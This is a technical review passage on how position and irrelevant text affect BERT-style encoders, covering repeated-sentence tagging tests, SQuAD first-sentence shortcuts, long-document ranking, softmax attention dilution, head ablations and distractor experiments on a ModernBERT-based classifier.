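ERNIE is an encoder with knowledge from outside its training text, and RoFormer is a version of BERT with rotary position encoding. GPT-2 and BLOOM are generative models that process text only from left to right.

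Every model did worse on later copies, and the encoders lost most of the points by the fifth copy. In most of the encoders, recall fell while precision stayed fairly stable, so they missed names more often than they tagged false ones. Part-of-speech tagging showed the same pattern, with BERT falling from 95.7 to 95.0 on web text and from 78.6 to 74.4 on tweets. The parts of speech are spread evenly across positions in the tweets, so uneven tag placement can't explain that drop. However, the tweets are very short, and only 0.1% have 50 words or more.

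### Does repetition isolate position?

The tenth copy of a sentence differs from the sentence on its own in more than position. The input is about ten times as long, so attention is spread over more tokens. Each word is also repeated in nine other copies, which is unlike anything in the training data, and nine separators divide the copies, whereas BERT's pretraining inputs joined only two pieces of text.

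RoFormer and the two relative versions of BERT use only the distances between tokens, so adding 100 to every position number wouldn't affect them. They still lost 4 to 5 points on CoNLL-2003, while ordinary BERT lost 2.3. Their losses must come from the longer input, the new distances, the repetition, or how far a token is from either end of the input. BERT's loss might have the same causes.

Short pretraining sequences probably don't explain BERT's drop. If a 12-token sentence is repeated, its tenth copy starts at about position 118, still within the 128 positions that BERT used in every pretraining step. ELECTRA was pretrained more on long sequences, yet its drop was three times as large.

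The published F1 tables compare the tenth copy of a sentence with the sentence alone. Comparing the tenth copy with the first copy in the same input would be a fairer test, since the input length and the surrounding repeated text would be the same for both.

For absolute encodings, an even cleaner method is to change only the position numbers and leave the text alone. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, for example by numbering a sentence from 101 instead of 1. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones at shifts of up to 300, while the other models they tested got much worse. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and three other models on small sentence-classification tasks, and all four did worse when tested at a different shift from the one used in fine-tuning. Absolute position can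 therefore cause errors by itself, and fine-tuning can create the problem in an encoder that didn't have it. The size of the effect may be different in tagging, since these were classification tasks.

### Two changes to the training data

Ben Amor and colleagues tried two remedies on BERT, and the results help to separate the causes. The first, random position shifts, resembles what Sinha and colleagues did but is applied during training. Each training sentence keeps its words and length but starts at a random position. "Ada Okafor joined" might have positions 1, 2 and 3 in one training step and 201, 202 and 203 in another. BERT's special first token stays at position 0.

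The second remedy joins the training sentences of a batch into inputs of up to 512 tokens, in several random orders. A name then appears at many positions, in long inputs, and among unrelated sentences. The F1 scores were:

| Training | CoNLL-2003, sentence alone | Tenth copy | OntoNotes, sentence alone | Tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 81.8 |
| Random position shifts | 90.9 | 89.6 | 83.9 | 81.4 |
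| Sentences joined in random order | 90.9 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 81.5 |

On CoNLL-2003, random shifts recovered 1.3 of the 2.3 points that BERT had lost. The shifts change only position numbers, so this is good evidence that absolute position caused about half of the drop. Joining sentences recovered slightly more and also raised the score for the tenth copy of a tweet from 74.4 to 78.1, almost as high as for a tweet alone.

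Neither remedy helped on OntoNotes, where the differences were no larger than the variation between training runs. OntoNotes has seven times as many sequences as CoNLL-2003, and its entities are spread over more positions, so BERT may already have had enough training on late positions. That would explain why the shifts didn't help, but not why BERT still lost 2 points. Training on long, mixed inputs didn't help either, so the repetition itself is a plausible cause of the loss. If so, BERT would lose less on ordinary documents than it did in the test.

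Random shifts add no computation. Joining sentences adds a lot during training, although Ben Amor and colleagues say both methods take little computation. Their batches hold 16 sentences. If all 16 fit into one window, joining them produces 16 inputs that each contain every sentence, so the encoder processes 16 times as many tokens.

Programmers who have whole documents can use real neighbouring sentences instead, as Luoma and Pyysalo did. This raised their English score by 1.7 points, whereas joining random sentences raised the score for single sentences by only 0.2. No position in the window was reliably best for their taggers, so text before a name is not harmful in itself. It misleads a tagger mainly when the training examples had no such text.

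### When the answer is always in the same place

So far, the problem has been a lack of practice with late positions. Training data can also teach an encoder that position predicts the answer. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, took the 28,263 SQuAD training questions whose answers are in the first sentence of the passage and trained three networks on those alone. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equally large random sample. F1 on the ordinary development questions was:

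| Network | Random sample | First-sentence answers only |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 |

BERT scored 85.8 on questions with answers in the first sentence, but only 12.1 on the rest. XLNet, which uses a relative position encoding, did only slightly better. BiDAF, an older recurrent network that reads word by word, also learned to favor the first sentence, even though it has no position vectors. The training data therefore matters more here than the position encoding.

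Even cutting each training passage down to its first sentence raised BERT's score to 81.2. With no later sentences in the training data, BERT couldn't learn to reject them. Shuffling the sentences raised the score to 81.9, but it destroys the order of the text. Randomising the position numbers while keeping them in ascending order raised the score only to 50.5, presumably because the first sentence still had the lowest numbers.

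The most effective remedy that left the passages intact gives the shortcut to BERT for free during training. If pᵢ is BERT's probability that the answer starts at token i, training uses

p̂ᵢ = softmax(log pᵢ + g · bᵢ)

where bᵢ is 1 for tokens in the first sentence and 0 for all others, and g is a weight that the network learns for each example. Since g · bᵢ already favours the first sentence, BERT gains little by learning to favour it too, and has to use the words to find the answer. After training, the program drops the extra term and uses pᵢ alone.

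With a learned g, the correction raised F1 from 37.5 to 81.6. With g fixed at 1, F1 reached only 42.2. The learned g averaged 7.42, which multiplies the odds of a first-sentence token by about 1,700. A g of 1 multiplies them by only 2.7, so BERT still learns most of the shortcut itself.

The results above come from an extreme dataset. After training on the whole of SQuAD, where about a third of the answers are in the first sentence, BERT scored 88.7 on first-sentence questions and 88.6 on the others. The remedy didn't improve the overall score. A tagger is also less exposed to this shortcut because it learns from a label on every token, whereas an answer extractor learns to choose one place in each passage.

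### Evidence late in long documents

In collections of long documents, relevant passages normally cluster at certain positions. *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* (Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues, 2022) estimates that 86% of the relevant passages in MS MARCO, a large collection of web pages and search queries, start within the first 477 tokens of the document. In its comparison of over 20 models that rank documents for a query, reading the whole document instead of the first 512 tokens improved the ranking by at most 5% on average.

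MS MARCO FarRelevant is a test set built from shorter passages. Each document contains one relevant passage, which never starts before token 512. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each query where the right document comes first, 1/2 where it comes second, and so on. Shuffling the candidates at random gives 0.052.

| Ranking model | Trained on MS MARCO only | After training on FarRelevant |
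|---|---|---|
| BERT on separate chunks, highest score counts | 0.297 | 0.328 |
| BERT on separate chunks, small transformer on top | 0.243 | 0.419 |
| Longformer on the whole document | 0.233 | 0.399 |
| MosaicBERT on the whole document | 0.120 | 0.397 |

Before extra training on 50,000 queries with late evidence, the simplest of the four methods performed best. It restarts the position numbering at 1 in every chunk, so BERT processes a passage late in the document the same way as an early one. The other three methods had learned to rely on early text. After the extra training, they overtook the simplest method by a wide margin, which shows that they could use late text all along.

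MosaicBERT's attention penalty grows linearly with distance, and these models read the query before the document, so a late passage is also far from the query. This may explain MosaicBERT's low initial score, but training closed almost all of its gap to Longformer. The documents are random passages joined together, so the size of these effects in real documents is uncertain.

### Position bias in newer encoders

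Most tests from 2025 and 2026 also come from search. Many search systems use an encoder to turn each document into a single vector, then compare it with a vector for the query. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) found that such systems do much worse when the relevant text comes late in the document, while models that read the query and document together are largely unaffected. FarRelevant shows that models that read both together can also be affected when their training data are skewed.

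Late passages often come from long documents, which may be harder for other reasons. *PosIR* (2026) separates the effect of position from that of length and still finds position bias, which grows with document length.

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, tested whether position bias comes from the training data. They fine-tuned eight models, including BERT, Longformer and two sizes of ModernBERT, on about 41,000 queries each. Depending on the training set, the answers were all in the first third of the documents, all in the middle third, all in the last third, or spread equally across the three. All eight models came to favour the part of the document that held the answers in training.

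On one test of ranking quality, scored from 0 to 1, the larger ModernBERT scored 0.778 for early evidence and 0.447 for late evidence after training on early answers. After training on late answers, it scored 0.475 and 0.743. The model's rotary encoding therefore didn't prevent the position bias or determine its direction.

Balanced training reduced the gap between the best and worst positions by 56% to 87% compared with the most biased version of each model, and average scores stayed about as high as with the best skewed training. But on three standard search benchmarks, training on early answers scored higher on average than balanced training (0.393 versus 0.345), because two of the three have most of their evidence near the start. A programmer who picks a model by its benchmark score may therefore pick the more biased one.

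In *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026) ran a test that is closer to tagging than tests of search vectors are, because a tagger uses each token's vector rather than one vector for the whole document. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles in every possible order, so that each article appeared in every position. Using jina-v3, an encoder with a window of 8,192 tokens, they averaged each article's token vectors and compared the result with the vector for the article on its own. The match was closest for the article in first place and weaker for later ones. Some change is desirable, since context is supposed to alter token vectors, but unrelated articles should not alter the later ones more. Whether the drift causes tagging errors remains untested.

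Pretraining on longer texts does little for ordinary tagging scores. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025), extending the training of two ModernBERT encoders to longer texts changed their entity F1 by +0.14 and −0.47 points. These overall scores could hide lower accuracy late in the text if most test sentences are short. Programmers can check for this by scoring entities separately by position in the window.

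## How attention treats distant tokens

To work out who "She" is, an encoder may need a name that occurs several hundred tokens earlier. Full self-attention gives every token in the window some weight, including that name. But the weights for "She" add up to 1, and in a longer window more tokens share them. Attention dilution is the fall in weight caused by this sharing alone, so it would happen even in an encoder with no preference for nearby tokens.

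### Why weights shrink as the input grows

Attention turns scores into weights with a function called softmax. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2025) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight must shrink towards zero as the number of tokens grows.

The proof is short. Let e₁ to eₙ be one token's scores with the n tokens in the window, all between a lowest value m and a highest value M. The weight on token k is

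αₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σₗ exp(eₗ)

The numerator is at most exp(M). The denominator has n terms, each at least exp(m), so it is at least n · exp(m). The weight is therefore at most exp(M − m) / n. Swapping m and M in the argument gives a lower limit. With δ = M − m, the spread of the scores:

exp(−δ) / n ≤ αₖ ≤ exp(δ) / n

Both limits are constants divided by n, so doubling the number of tokens halves them. This applies to every token, including the best match.

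Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points above all the others, which have equal scores. Its weight is exp(5) / (exp(5) + n − 1), where exp(5) is about 148. To keep half of the weight, its lead over the others must be ln(n − 1):

| Tokens in the window | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.83 | 3.4 |
| 512 | 0.23 | 6.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.02 | 9.0 |

The necessary lead grows slowly, by about 0.7 each time the window doubles. An encoder could compensate by producing larger scores for longer inputs, but Veličković and colleagues showed that a transformer with a finite vocabulary can do this only up to a limit. A finite set of input vectors fits inside a bounded region, and the small networks between the attention steps are continuous functions, which map bounded regions to bounded regions. Attention returns a weighted average of value vectors, which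 stays within the same bounds as those vectors, however many there are. Queries and keys therefore stay within fixed bounds, and so do their dot products.

The proof covers BERT's kind of attention, but it describes inputs that grow indefinitely. At a given length, the upper limit only matters if exp(δ) is not much larger than n. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread δ in two sizes of Gemma, a generative model, on a file of about 4,000 tokens of program code. It averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At 5.7, no token in an input of that length can get more than about 7% of the weight. But the spread in the smaller model ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, so dilution constrains some heads far more than others. A head with a spread of 14.8 could still put over 99% of its weight on one token. Each token in Gemma attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the spread may be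 different in an encoder.

In the same paper, a small network with a single attention head was trained to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 70.1% on sets of 512 and 15.7% on sets of 8,192. The head's weights spread out as the sets grew, which the lemma predicts. Larger sets also tend to contain more items close to the largest one, so the head had to make finer distinctions as well as choose among more items.

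### When a small weight is enough

A drop in a token's attention weight does not necessarily change what a layer computes. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, point out that the value matrix can set the values of irrelevant tokens to zero. If the relevant token has a weight of 0.02 and all other values are zero, the result is 0.02 times the relevant value, which is shorter but points in the same direction. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can then restore its length.

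This works less well in BERT than in the idealised case. BERT adds the attention output to the token's existing vector before normalising the sum, so an output 50 times shorter changes the sum much less. The values of irrelevant tokens are also unlikely to be exactly zero, and thousands of small contributions can add up.

Liu and colleagues tested generative transformers on a task that needs only one bit of memory. Each sequence contains instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the last bit written. After training on 512-token sequences in which about 80% of instructions were "ignore", the models still made occasional errors on sequences with about 98% "ignore" instructions, where the last written bit is often far away. They also made errors on sequences with only about 10%, where it is usually close, so distance can't be the only cause. A training penalty for spread-out attention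 cut errors by about a factor of ten but didn't eliminate them. Concentrated attention only helps if the right token has the highest score, and some of the resulting heads put nearly all their weight on the wrong token.

The table above assumes that every other token scores 5 points below the relevant one. Text that looks nothing like the evidence may score much lower. With a lead of 10, the relevant token would keep a weight of 0.73 even among 8,192 tokens. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested this difference in five generative models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The rest was either neutral filler, such as random words, or other statements in the same form.

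With neutral filler, one of the models stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens or more. Statements that gave the river a different code caused most of the drop in accuracy. Across the five models, on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the attention weight left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models' predictions worsened, while input length explained 2% to 8%.

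These results suggest that the number of tokens matters less than how many of them resemble the evidence. For a program that looks for Okafor's employer, sentences about other people's employers would be the harmful additions. However, the inputs were artificial and the models were not encoders. The next section covers experiments that test fine-tuned encoders on irrelevant text.

### Where BERT's attention goes

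The arithmetic only limits the weights, so how BERT distributes them has to be measured. Clark and colleagues recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads of the smaller BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. Most heads put little weight on the token they were updating. Four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next one. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that no single word got more than about 10%.

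Some attention heads find a word by its grammatical role, wherever it is in the text. One head gave the highest weight to a direct object's verb in 87% of cases, while a rule that always picks the word at the best fixed distance was right in 40%. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing with 65% accuracy, compared with 27% for a rule that always picks the nearest earlier mention.

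Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, averaged attention weights by relative position in 1,800 sentence pairs of at most 64 tokens. They corrected for short texts having few pairs of distant tokens. Heads in the early layers attended mostly to earlier tokens, and most heads in the later layers attended mostly to later ones. German and Arabic versions of BERT showed the same shift.

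In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020) sorted the attention heads of the larger BERT by distance, after fine-tuning the model on SQuAD. They measured the share of each head's attention that went to the token itself, to tokens in each of 16 distance bands, and to four markers: the special first token, the separator token that ends each text, commas and full stops. A clustering program then divided the 384 heads into four groups. The descriptions in the table are simplified.

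Guan and colleagues also disabled each group of heads in two ways. They either set all its attention weights to zero, so the heads contributed nothing, or gave every token the same weight, so the heads contributed the average of the whole input. The intact model had an F1 of 89.7.

| Group | Share of heads | Main location | F1 with weights at zero | F1 with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad heads (distant tokens) | 26% | early layers | 87.6 | 84.2 |
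| Local heads (nearby tokens) | 26% | nearly all layers | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Mixed heads (distant tokens and markers) | 34% | middle layers | 81.9 | 11.2 |
| Marker heads (mostly markers) | 13% | later layers | 88.6 | 59.1 |

BERT hardly works without its local heads. Broad heads attend to distant tokens the most, but removing them lowers performance by only 2 points, and most of their benefit remains even when they give every token the same weight. They probably supply a general summary of the text, which dilution would hardly damage. Mixed heads need their exact weights, so dilution is more likely to cause errors there.

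### Attention within and between sentences

Guan and colleagues then removed only part of each head's attention, either to tokens in the same sentence or to tokens in other sentences:

| Attention removed | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 89.7 |
| Within sentences, from local heads | 25.3 |
| Between sentences, from local heads | 89.9 |
| Within sentences, from mixed heads | 87.8 |
| Between sentences, from mixed heads | 85.9 |
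| Within sentences, from all except local heads | 80.2 |
| Between sentences, from all except mixed heads | 84.1 |
| Between sentences, from all except local heads | 15.6 |

Local heads operate within sentences, and preventing them from attending outside a sentence does no harm. Mixed heads can carry almost all the information between sentences, since F1 stays at 84.1 when only they can attend across sentences. Removing this attention from the mixed heads lowers F1 by only 3.8 points, so the broad and marker heads can apparently replace much of what is lost. F1 collapses when the mixed, broad and marker heads all lose their attention between sentences.

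Other tasks may depend less on other sentences than SQuAD does. In SQuAD, the question and the passage are separate texts in the same input, so removing attention between sentences also removes most of the model's means of using the question to find the answer. An entity tagger has no question to read, and Luoma and Pyysalo's taggers lost about 2 points of F1 in most languages when they received single sentences. However, those taggers were also fine-tuned on single sentences, so they could adapt to the missing context.

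A sentence boundary is also an imperfect measure of distance. "March" and "She" are almost next to each other in the example text but belong to different sentences. The tests therefore show that BERT uses attention across sentences, but not how far that attention reaches.

### Attention to the separator token

Much of BERT's attention goes to tokens with no content. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. This token occurred twice in each 128-token passage, so an even spread would have given it about 1/64 of the attention. Heads in the early layers often attended to the special first token, and heads in the last layers to full stops and commas. *What are you sinking?* (2025) reports a similar shift in attention from the start token to the end token in BERT and in XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. The survey *Attention Sink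 in Transformers* (2026) classes these tokens as attention sinks, which receive a large weight regardless of their meaning.

Clark and colleagues interpret attention to the separator as a way for a head to do nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't give every token a weight of zero. In the head that links direct objects to their verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also calculated how much BERT's word predictions would change if the weight on the separator changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards, where the separator starts to receive a lot of attention, the effect was very small.

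*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) explains how a large weight can have so little effect. A token contributes its weight multiplied by a transformed version of its vector, and in BERT the separator's transformed vector tends to be short. Suppose the separator has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1, while "Ada" has a weight of 0.1 and a transformed vector of length 2. The separator's contribution then has length 0.06 and Ada's has length 0.2, even though the separator has six times the weight.

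The tests on SQuAD fit this explanation. Setting the marker heads' weights to zero lowered F1 by about 1 point, but making them equal lowered it by more than 30. If these heads normally contribute almost nothing, removing them should do little harm. With equal weights, they add an average of the whole input to every token, which later layers were not trained to handle.

This suggests that long inputs may also cause errors in a less obvious way. When a head's function doesn't apply, the head must keep most of its weight on the separator to avoid adding unwanted content. Dilution lowers that weight just as it lowers the weight on a relevant name, so in a long window these heads might start to add such content. The SQuAD result makes this plausible, but it came from forcing the weights to be equal, a far more extreme change than gradual dilution.

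Pascual and colleagues interpret the separator differently. They traced attention heads' outputs back to the original input and concluded that the separator stores general context, which other tokens then collect. Their measure divides each token's contribution by the total, so it shows where a head's information comes from but not how much the head contributes. A head that contributes almost nothing can still draw that small amount from the whole text.

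The separator also has little opportunity to gather context through attention. Clark and colleagues found that separators put more than 90% of their attention on themselves and each other. Most likely, the separator holds some general context, perhaps from the early layers, but most of the attention to it has little effect. Function words and punctuation may be different. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that in generative models, function tokens can contribute through the context stored in their vectors, which average attention weights do not reveal.

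### How much BERT depends on neighbouring words

*On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2020) reports two tests that address distance more directly. The first measured how strongly each token's attention output in a layer responds to a small change in another token's vector. It compared tokens within two places, tokens further away but grammatically related, and all others. On 100 sentences from each of four language-understanding tasks, the nearest tokens had the largest average effect, distant grammatical relatives had a smaller effect, and the remaining tokens had a negligible effect.

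These figures are averages per token. A token has only four neighbours within two places but may share the input with hundreds of unrelated tokens, whose combined effect need not be negligible. Tests on short sentences can't show whether that effect adds up in a long document.

In the second test, they trained versions of BERT in which every head could use only nearby tokens. The tasks were to decide whether two questions mean the same (QQP), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The scores are percentages:

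| Tokens each head could use | QQP | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.9 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 90.8 |
| Up to 6 on each side | 90.5 | 90.7 | 81.2 | 89.0 |
| Up to 2 on each side | 90.1 | 89.8 | 80.6 | 88.3 |

The losses are small, at most about 3 points. But BERT can still use distant information when its heads are local, because each layer passes information on to the next. With a range of 6 tokens, information can travel 6 places in the first layer, 12 by the second and 72 by the twelfth. Even a range of 2 allows 24 places by the twelfth layer, more than the length of many sentences. The test therefore shows that BERT can move information across a short text in small steps, but not that an encoder can do without distant tokens in a long one.

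The restriction also did not remove dilution. Pande and colleagues calculated the weights over all tokens first, then set the weights of distant tokens to zero without rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Distant tokens therefore contributed nothing but still reduced the weights of nearby ones. A later section covers encoders that calculate the weights over nearby tokens only.

Longer structures are harder to recover from BERT's vectors, even within a sentence. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) cites a test in which researchers used the vectors to reconstruct the phrases in each sentence. F1 was over 80% for two-word phrases, under 70% for five-word phrases and under 60% for ten-word phrases. Some of the drop may come from the task, since longer phrases are rarer and have more complicated structure. But an extractor that looks for long spans, such as full descriptions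 of a disease, has to work with the same vectors.

### Why an attention weight is weak evidence of influence

A token's contribution to a prediction depends on the length of its vector as well as its attention weight, so the highest weight alone is not a reliable explanation. Strong attention from "She" to "Ada", for example, does not establish that the encoder has resolved the pronoun. As the separator shows, a high weight on a short vector contributes little, while a lower weight on a long vector can contribute more. In a few of the flip-flop models, Liu and colleagues found the highest weight on an irrelevant token even though the prediction was correct. When they multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, the relevant token ranked highest.

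A second problem is that each position's vector comes to mix information from several tokens. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "Brightwell" also contains information about the words around it, so a head in the tenth layer that attends to this position may be collecting information about "Okafor" or "joined". The attention weight describes only the step between positions in that layer, not the mixing in earlier layers.

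Pascual and colleagues compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much a head's output changes when an earlier vector changes very slightly. Gradients with respect to the layer's own input agreed closely with the attention weights, with a correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads. For gradients with respect to the original tokens, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. Attention weights therefore describe well what a head does with its immediate input, but they are a poor guide to which words influenced it.

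Each head in BERT produces 64 numbers per token, so once an input has clearly more than 64 tokens, many different sets of attention weights can give exactly the same 64 numbers. Pascual and colleagues therefore used only inputs of up to 64 tokens. In a full 512-token window, two heads with very different attention patterns could produce the same output.

Attention weights can still be useful. In the secret-code task, the weight on the evidence predicted the models' failures much better than length did. But Liu had picked the eight heads in each model that attended most to the evidence in a short input, and the correct answer was known. Even then, the weight explained only 2% to 10% of the variation when no statement contradicted the evidence. A programmer who inspects a random head in a tagger has much less information.

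### Gradients and removal tests

Gradients follow information through all the layers and can give a figure for every pair of tokens without altering the text, but they describe only very small changes. Replacing "Ada" with "Tom" is a large change, and its effect may differ a lot from the gradient's estimate.

Removing part of the input and observing the result gives more direct evidence, but the result depends on what else the input contains. If a document names Okafor twice, deleting one mention may change nothing because the other provides the same information. Removal can also lower accuracy by itself. Liu hid neutral filler from the model's attention while leaving the evidence in its original position. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 46 points lower than with the filler visible. The filler contained nothing useful, so the loss must come from the unfamiliar gap in the input.

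In the SQuAD tests, Guan and colleagues did not retrain BERT after removing attention. Part of the drop to an F1 of 7.6 without local heads may therefore come from giving later layers vectors unlike any they received in training. Pande and colleagues avoided this problem by training their restricted versions. Their scores measure what BERT can learn to do without distant attention, whereas the SQuAD scores reflect what one trained BERT relies on, so a large loss without retraining is compatible with a small loss with it.

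A simple alternative for a tagger is to replace a distant sentence with another of the same length and compare the tags. This keeps the input natural and the positions unchanged, and it measures the tagger's output directly. Distant text is misleading the tagger if the tags change when the replacement has no bearing on them, and the tagger isn't using the evidence if the tags stay the same when the replacement should change them.

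### Measurements on newer models

There appear to be no published measurements of attention by distance in ModernBERT or similar encoders. The closest recent study of an encoder, *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (Halevi, Tzach and colleagues, 2025), compared the vectors that each head of the original BERT produced for different tokens in 128-token inputs. In the early layers, tokens with similar vectors occurred at almost any distance from each other. In the middle layers they were very close together, and in the last layers slightly further apart.

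In the last layer, the average distance between similar tokens was below 50 for all heads but one. That average alone is weak evidence of a preference for nearby tokens, since two random positions in a 128-token input are about 43 places apart on average. Short distances were the most common, which is better evidence. The other head matched repeated words across the whole input, which could help link mentions of the same name. But similar vectors don't prove that information passed between the two tokens.

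Newer measurements come from models that generate text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured attention in Mistral-7B over windows of 2,048 tokens, excluding the attention sink. About 45% of the remaining attention fell into categories for tokens 1 to 64 places back, and 17% went to function tokens further away. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) used gradients to measure how much a prediction depends on earlier text, and found that this dependence declines slowly with distance. Between a fifth and a third of it was on text more than 512 tokens back.

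Sheriff (2026), in *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing*, studied a model closer to BERT. It reads in both directions and generates text by filling in masked tokens. Sheriff measured how much distant text changes the predicted probabilities for a masked token when the nearby text stays the same. On average, this influence fell exponentially with distance, with a scale of about 26 tokens at short range. At that rate, it would drop to 37% of its initial value after 26 tokens and to about 2% after 100.

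In the worst cases, however, distant text still had a large influence. This matters for structured prediction because the average is dominated by masked words that are easy to guess from their neighbours, while a pronoun may depend entirely on a name several paragraphs earlier. Researchers studying coreference or relation extraction would have to measure these long-range cases separately.

ModernBERT may not follow either pattern, because most of its layers limit attention to nearby tokens. Information from distant tokens has to arrive through the few layers that attend to the whole window, or in small steps through the local layers. Dilution is limited in the local layers, where the number of tokens sharing the attention stays fixed, but it can still occur in the global layers, where up to 8,192 tokens share it.

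## What irrelevant text does to a fine-tuned encoder

Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, tested directly whether irrelevant text misleads an encoder by adding some to the input and counting the errors. They used Laya, a public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as whether a customer's comment is positive, neutral or negative.

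Laya's encoder is ModernBERT-large. The input contains the question, then the answer options, each preceded by a mask token, and then the text. A small output layer turns the vectors at the mask tokens into a probability for each option. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), ten of the encoder's 28 layers attend to the whole input, and the other 18 use local attention with a 128-token span.

By default, Laya uses only 512 tokens of ModernBERT's window, and the question and options took up 26 to 67 of those in the tests. The program drops the end of any text that doesn't fit. A flag in the usage record marks the cut, but the answer looks like any other. The multilingual version of Laya also cuts text without warning, at 1,024 tokens, according to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026).

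### How Khan and T built the test documents

Khan and T built their documents instead of collecting them, so that they would know exactly where the evidence was. The evidence was a short text, usually 20 to 60 tokens long, that a large language model had written and labelled, such as "Wow. Just wow. Incredible service." The texts came from five tasks, including sentiment, urgency and a choice of 12 topics.

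In the main test, they placed each of 177 such texts in a 1,800-token document otherwise made up of office notices about things like room bookings and taxi receipts. The evidence started at one of ten places between the first token and token 1,500. Laya processed every document with windows of 512, 768, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

The study compared the released version of Laya with two versions fine-tuned further. The short-text version was trained on 2,818 short texts. The long-text version was trained on the same texts plus 761 longer copies, each with 100 to 900 words of office text around the original.

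### When the evidence is outside the window

When the window contained none of the evidence, the released version was right 26.4% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 27.0%, and always choosing each question's most common label would have scored 35.6%. Low accuracy is expected when the model never receives the evidence, but the output gives no sign of the problem.

The released version gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.57, whether or not the evidence was in the window. In a comparison between an answer given with the evidence and one given without it, either was equally likely to have the higher probability. A programmer therefore can't catch these errors by rejecting answers with low probabilities. The long-text version's probabilities were even more misleading. When the evidence was missing, 59% of its answers still passed a threshold of 0.9, and 65% of those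 were wrong, compared with 18% when the evidence was visible. A threshold that works well on short texts can therefore fail badly on long ones.

The probabilities are relative to the other options and depend on the tokens in the window, and office notices alone are enough to produce a strong preference for one option. For documents with no evidence, the released version gave the same answer to the sentiment question 91% of the time, and the short-text version gave the same answer every time. Accuracy on such documents depends only on how often that default answer is right, so it can fall below chance.

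The truncation flag is more reliable because it catches every cut, but it doesn't show whether the missing text mattered. In two thirds of the flagged requests, the evidence was still in the window. That share depends on how Khan and T placed the evidence, so it would be different in real documents. They recommend processing a flagged text again with a larger window or in pieces, instead of rejecting it.

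### When the evidence is visible

To measure the effect of irrelevant text alone, Khan and T used a window of 2,048 tokens, which held every document in full. They added up to 800 tokens of distractors before, around or after the evidence, and varied the kind of text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the position of the evidence:

| Version | Distractors | None | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 800 tokens |
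|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Office notices | 79 | 61 | 52 | 52 |
| Released | Encyclopedic sentences | 79 | 65 | 61 | 57 |
| Released | Texts from the other tasks | 79 | 48 | 46 | 42 |
| Long-text | Office notices | 94 | 77 | 76 | 76 |
| Long-text | Encyclopedic sentences | 94 | 77 | 72 | 80 |
| Long-text | Texts from the other tasks | 94 | 61 | 48 | 44 |

The first 100 tokens of irrelevant text do most of the damage. 800 tokens of office notices did no more harm than 300. Attention dilution is therefore probably not the main cause, since it should keep lowering accuracy as the text grows. Khan and T suggest that Laya's prediction depends on the document as a whole, so a document made up mostly of office notices looks unremarkable. They did not test this, but it fits the results, because distractors already make up most of the text at 100 tokens. A 25-token comment is 20% of the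 text with 100 tokens of distractors and 3% with 800.

This explanation also suggests that some of the errors may not be real errors, because the question doesn't specify which sentence to judge. If one delighted comment appears among 800 tokens of office notices, "neutral" is a defensible description of the whole text. Texts from the other tasks make the problem worse because they can express moods or report faults of their own. An entity tagger or relation extractor decides about particular tokens or names, so its task is less ambiguous and it might lose less accuracy.

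How closely the irrelevant text resembles the evidence doesn't fully predict the damage either. For the sentiment question, Khan and T also surrounded positive and negative comments with neutral ones. With 800 tokens of neutral comments, the released version fell from 100% to 88%, while the short-text version fell from 100% to 53%. The comparison uses few comments, but it suggests that fine-tuning on short texts can make an encoder easier to distract.

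### Text before and after the evidence

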